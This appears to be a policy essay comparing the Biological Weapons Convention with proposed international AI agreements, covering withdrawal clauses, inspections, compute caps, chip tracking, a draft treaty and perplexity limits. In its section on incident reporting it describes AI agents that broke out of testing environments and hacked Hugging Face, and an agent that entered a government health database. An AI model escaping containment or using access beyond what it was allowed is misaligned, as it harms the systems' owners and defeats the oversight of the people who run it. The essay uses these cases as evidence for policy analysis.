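In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the Convention to learn how an AI agreement should end. The Convention has no expiry date. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" require it, but it must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. No state has done so. Under similar clauses in other treaties, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

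Finke recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years, rather than indefinitely, and caps training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

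The difference in duration makes sense. The Convention exempts peaceful work, so a country can accept a permanent ban and still have vaccines and a biotechnology industry. A cap on training compute would restrict medical models as well as military ones, and pressure to lift it would grow as the missed benefits added up.

The Soviet Union could have lawfully left the Convention on three months' notice, but it stayed in while building its arsenal, so the fact that the withdrawal clause has gone unused is not good evidence of loyalty to the Convention. Leaving would have exposed the programme, whereas staying carried almost no risk because nobody could check. An exit clause gives a dissatisfied government an alternative to cheating only if cheating is risky. This matters for Finke's proposal because he assumes that the great powers would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations,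 and a secret violation does not damage a reputation until someone discovers it.

### Whether inspections would have stopped the Soviet Union

Wasil and colleagues write that the lack of a verification protocol "permitted" non-compliance with the Convention. They also attribute the failure to detect the Soviet programme to this lack, though two of their own cases complicate this account.

Iran began its secret nuclear work in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when it was already subject to IAEA inspection. The inspectors did not find it, and an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002, much as Pasechnik and Alibek exposed the Soviet programme. In both cases the decisive information came from people who had turned against the government, even though Iran was subject to inspection and the Soviet biological programme was not.

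IAEA inspectors made a large difference after the revelations. They went to Iran and found it in breach of its obligations. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and much closer monitoring. The agency could then confirm that Iran was keeping to the deal at first, including for a time after the United States abandoned it in 2018. Britain and the United States had no such inspectorate to turn to after Pasechnik defected, and had to rely on private complaints and on visits that their Soviet hosts controlled. An inspectorate may be poor at discovering a hidden programme and still be very good at turning a tip into a finding that other governments accept.

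Syria's case shows a different limit, which is that governments can have the facts and still not agree to act on them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators established this, but the organisation's members did not suspend Syria's rights until April 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. An AI inspectorate that reported to the Council would face a worse obstacle, since the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto.

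None of this proves that inspections fail to deter. Governments that considered a secret programme and decided against it leave no public record, so a list of known violations will always make verification look worse than it is.

The lack of inspections might also have given Moscow a motive to cheat. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *mysteries of the soviet biological weapons program* (2012), Soviet officials were completely convinced that the Americans must be breaking the treaty as well. Some former Soviet biologists later recalled intelligence officers arguing that a treaty without verification would be pointless unless the other side meant to cheat. If that belief was sincere, inspections of American laboratories might have weakened it. But the Soviet programme was decades older than the treaty, and Moscow opposed inspections, which a leadership worried mainly about American cheating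 would have had good reason to request.

That opposition is the most serious objection to the claim that missing verification caused the violation. A treaty with inspectors was never on offer in 1972, so the realistic alternative was no treaty, and the Soviet programme would probably have continued in that case too. It might even have been smaller, since the treaty may have made a secret arsenal more valuable by disarming everyone else. Moscow set up Biopreparat soon after signing, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

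The lack of verification probably did not create the programme, but it made the violation safer and easier to deny, and left other governments with little they could do once they knew. The warning for AI is therefore narrower but still serious. Inspection provisions will not restrain a government that is determined to cheat and able to keep inspectors out. But if a government refuses all inspection, its rivals learn something useful before anyone signs.

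### What a ban without inspectors still does

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes the Convention as the only international treaty against the deliberate use of disease as a weapon, and notes that critics have long called it weak. Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations and that Russia accuses the United States. Accused governments usually deny having such weapons rather than claim a right to them, which is one sign of the Convention's influence. A government that wants the weapons must therefore work in secret, so it cannot openly recruit staff or display the results, and it risks exposure by an insider. The Soviet Union managed to do this, but a smaller state might decide that the weapons were not worth the trouble.

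It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because biological weapons have never been very attractive to states with nuclear ones. Their limited appeal also made an unverified ban tolerable. Nixon could accept the risk of Soviet cheating because American security did not depend on Soviet compliance. The United States did not lose the Cold War, even though the Soviet programme continued for almost two decades.

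Governments considering an unverified AI agreement would also need to ask how badly off they would be if a rival cheated. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check that the other is complying, but an unverified promise is adequate because each has its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would gain little by abandoning the practice if it suspected the other had. An unverified promise would be far less adequate for a cap on training compute if governments believed that the first country past the cap would gain a lasting military advantage. A country that kept its word could then lose a great deal before it learned of the violation, and it would have no obvious equivalent of Nixon's nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

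### Yearly reports and incident lines for AI

Governments are now discussing exchanges of information about AI that resemble the Convention's confidence-building measures. The 21 countries that issued the September 2026 statement want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Later that week, after a summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

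Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observe that the summit produced no formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert.

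Among the Convention's reports, only the form on unusual outbreaks of disease closely resembles an incident line. Most of the other forms cover standing information, such as a list of laboratories. Incident reports may work better for AI than they did for biology, because governments often share an interest in hearing about accidents. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. When a model intrudes on a foreign system, the victim may well notice, and the developer's government has a strong reason to explain quickly that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

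The Sverdlovsk outbreak shows the limit of incident reporting. The accident happened inside a programme the Convention banned, so reporting it honestly would have meant admitting a violation. Governments can expect candour about accidents in permitted work, but they should not expect an incident line to reveal a training run that breaks a treaty.

Standing reports are meant instead to calm suspicion. Cross (2021) argues that transparency was also the real purpose of the draft protocol, since a military that works in secret may lead a rival to suspect a weapons programme and start its own. American and Chinese officials could easily fall into the same pattern over AI. But a report calms suspicion only if the other government believes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. Nobody checks reports under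 the Convention for either.

A useful AI report would therefore contain claims that another government could check against its own information, such as the location and capacity of large data centres, rather than general assurances about safety. Participation should be less of a problem than for the Convention, since an exchange between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's leading developers. Both governments would still have to decide in advance whether the reports are a first step towards inspections. The parties to the Convention agreed to exchange reports in 1986 and, forty years later, are still negotiating what should follow.

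## Whether AI development is as hard to verify as biology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that some technologies are much easier to inspect than others because of two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When distinguishability is low, satellites and spies reveal too little, so states need close inspections. Integration is how far a technology has spread through the civilian economy and the armed forces, and it affects how much inspectors will see that is unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's aircraft, but at a drone factory they may learn about many weapons and commercial products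 at once.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a treaty (long-range rockets since 1970) | Inspections expose a lot, but states can often do without them or restrict them (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953) |

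Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no verification.

The theory explains biology less well than it seems to. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical and biological technology as hard to distinguish between military and civilian uses, niche in the armed forces and widespread in civilian industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry, which has an inspectorate, among the technologies that states can inspect. Something other than these ratings must explain the difference. Mahley's and Ward's objections to the draft protocol suggest that it is the number of relevant sites and the small amount of material a violator needs.

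Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. In their view, military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose deep in the code. Governments will not show rivals that code because it also runs their other weapons and their industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, but accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

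This forecast is an extrapolation, because the data behind it cover weapons and weapon platforms but not the technologies that merely enable them. It also concerns military uses of AI, whereas a cap on training compute applies to civilian and military models alike, so an inspector would not have to tell them apart. How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can also change over time. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the 1960s partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets, and Washington stopped demanding inspections.

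Whether AI is as hard to verify as biology depends on whether outsiders can count the sites, whether inspectors can tell permitted from forbidden work, what secrets inspections would expose, whether a serious violation requires a large operation, and how quickly the technology makes the rules outdated.

### Counting the sites

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard they are to verify. A cluster that trains a leading model is an industrial installation with thousands of specialised chips, which need power, cooling and fast connections. It is hard to disguise as anything other than a data centre.

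Larger clusters of AI chips are harder to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure cluster size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They think clusters of more than 100,000 are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are informed guesses rather than test results, but they suggest that verification would be far easier than it was for Mahley, who faced thousands of American sites that could switch to weapons work.

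Governments can also track AI chips from the factory. Taiwan makes most of the world's supply, so inspectors could record new chips before anyone installed them. Biology has no such bottleneck, since a violator can grow a large stock from a small culture. The main gap in this approach is the chips that companies and governments already own, which inspectors would have to find.

The advantage ends once training is over. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so it resembles a microbial culture more than a missile. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, and no treaty could recall those. Daley concludes that monitors must catch a forbidden training run while it is in progress, because finding it afterwards gives no warning.

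### What a visit could establish

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a data centre, any more than by looking at a fermenter, whether it is being used for a permitted purpose. The chips may be answering customers' questions, training a permitted model or training a forbidden one. Daley notes that the same cluster can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Compliance with a limit on training compute is easier to judge than compliance with the Convention. Inspectors of a biological laboratory must decide what its owner intends, and even a complete inventory may not settle that. To enforce a compute limit, inspectors need to work out how many operations a training run used, which is mostly arithmetic if they have reliable records of which chips ran, for how long and on what task.

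The difficulty is getting records that a suspicious government would trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways of checking, three based on hardware and three on people, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chip features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. A treaty signed soon therefore could not use the hardware alarms that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

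Until such tools exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. A government that granted this access could have a workable verification system much earlier, but it would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

### What else inspectors would learn

Daley writes that a monitor checking a single training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training. This information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. American officials raised similar objections to inspecting biodefence laboratories and drug plants, although a data centre probably combines more military and commercial secrets in one place.

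A common reply is that better technology lets inspectors verify compliance while seeing less. For example, data centre operators could use cryptography to prove they obeyed a limit without disclosing how they trained the model. Daley accepts that this would help but argues that better monitoring also means better spying. An AI system that can spot a forbidden run in power readings and shipping records can also infer a company's release schedule from them. A government must worry about what a rival could learn from the data now and what more capable systems could extract from the stored data later.

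He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A version of this happened with the draft protocol in 2001, when the United States objected that inspections would reveal too much to inspectors while still failing to detect enough violations.

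Daley's main remedy is to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. He says nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that falls well short of a treaty regime. Governments had at least run trial visits to biological sites by 2001, whereas Daley is still calling for joint tests of this kind for AI.

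No technical test will determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

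### How much hardware a violation needs

Biology is at its most difficult here, since a single room might produce enough agent for a devastating attack. Training a leading AI model takes far more equipment, as a simple calculation shows. Take a run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Each chip contributes

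10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

so the run needs about 32,000 chips. By the estimates of Scher and colleagues, a foreign intelligence service could probably find a cluster of that size.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The number of chips needed to match the original model in 90 days then falls as follows:

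| Years later | If efficiency triples each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 |

At the faster rate, the cluster shrinks within two years to a size that Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, its hardware would cost about $28 million instead of $1 billion, so many companies and almost any government could afford it.

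The largest AI training runs today are therefore easier to verify than biology, but for any given level of capability this advantage will eventually disappear. A treaty could compensate by repeatedly lowering its compute limit, but inspectors would then have to watch more and smaller sites each year, and their task would come to resemble the one Mahley thought impossible.

However, the trend might slow under an agreement, because finding more efficient methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A violator with 900 chips would also have matched only a two-year-old model. Governments could tolerate that if they mainly fear falling behind a rival, since a country with 32,000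 chips would still be well ahead. But they could not if they fear what the model itself can do, such as helping its user build a weapon, because its age does not make it less dangerous.

Training compute can also understate a model's capability. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run. He still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, as a warning sign rather than a measure of danger.

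### A draft treaty designed around the problem

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, through a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site who can examine the code and data. The upper limit was below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The efficiency estimates suggest that a year later, 10^24 operations would achieve roughly what 3 to 6 × 10^24 had achieved before, so the limit would already permit a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3. To allow for such gains, the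 draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change.

To make the limits enforceable, governments would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days and keep a register of the chips. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, though Scher and colleagues concede that clusters this small would be difficult to find. The draft also discourages operators from housing AI chips with unrelated computers, much as the START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, these rules would deliberately make AI more distinguishable and reduce what inspectors see by accident. Governments could not impose similar rules on biotechnology without dismantling ordinary medicine and industry.

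Chip controls alone would work only for a limited time. If efficiency kept improving three to sixfold a year, developers could match today's models trained with 10^26 operations while staying within the 10^24 limit in roughly two and a half to four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI and research that would undermine verification. This goes further than the Convention, which bans development but not research. It also brings back the problem that chip monitoring avoided, because researchers don't need a large building to work on a new training method, and inspectors would have to judge what the work is for.

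Scher and colleagues expect verification to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of secret projects. But the number of skilled people may soon matter less. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing. If AI systems do much of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and governments will have fewer people to interview.

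It will also have fewer potential informers. The draft rightly includes protection and incentives for whistleblowers, but Pasechnik and Alibek revealed what they knew only after they had gone abroad. A government's promise to protect whistleblowers is worth little when that government is running the forbidden project, so offers of asylum abroad might matter more.

The draft also appears to repeat a weakness of Article VI of the Convention. Challenge inspections would be approved by a council, initially just the United States and China, acting by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each side's right to gather its own intelligence, which would help most with the largest data centres.

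### What an agreed limit could measure

If compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, negotiators could try to limit something closer to capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

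On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it registers gains in efficiency. A model trained on 900 chips with new methods would reach a perplexity limit at the same point as an equally good model trained on 32,000 chips with old methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Perplexity can also show a sudden change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,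 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns tasks such as writing code. In an example Lorica gives from OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could use the wait to develop better training methods. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

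Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the worry about gaming but think a limit would be better than nothing and could work alongside other measures. They note that Pachocki himself conceded several problems, including that companies are hard to compare and that the limit doesn't cover progress outside pretraining.

Loss has another drawback for a treaty between rivals, because satellites and power meters cannot detect it. Inspectors would have to run the model on secret text that its developer had never seen, and the developer would not want to give them the model. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Unless governments arranged access to the models, they would have to trust each company's figures, as the Convention's parties trust one another's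 yearly reports.
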